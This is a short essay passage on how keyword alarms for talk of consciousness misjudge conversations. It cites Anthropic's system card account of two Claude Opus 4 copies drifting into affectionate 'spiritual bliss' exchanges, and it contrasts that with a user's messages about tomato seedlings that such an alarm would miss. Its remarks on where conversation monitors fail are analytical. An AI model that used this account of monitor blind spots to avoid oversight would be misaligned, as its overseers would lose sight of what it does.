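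The same vocabulary occurs where no user is at risk. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of the model that drifted, without anyone steering them, toward gratitude, cosmic unity and what it called "spiritual bliss". The copies grew more affectionate and showed no hostility. An alarm triggered by talk of consciousness would have flagged these conversations, as it would flag novelists and philosophy students, but it would not have flagged any of Gus's eight messages about tomato seedlings.
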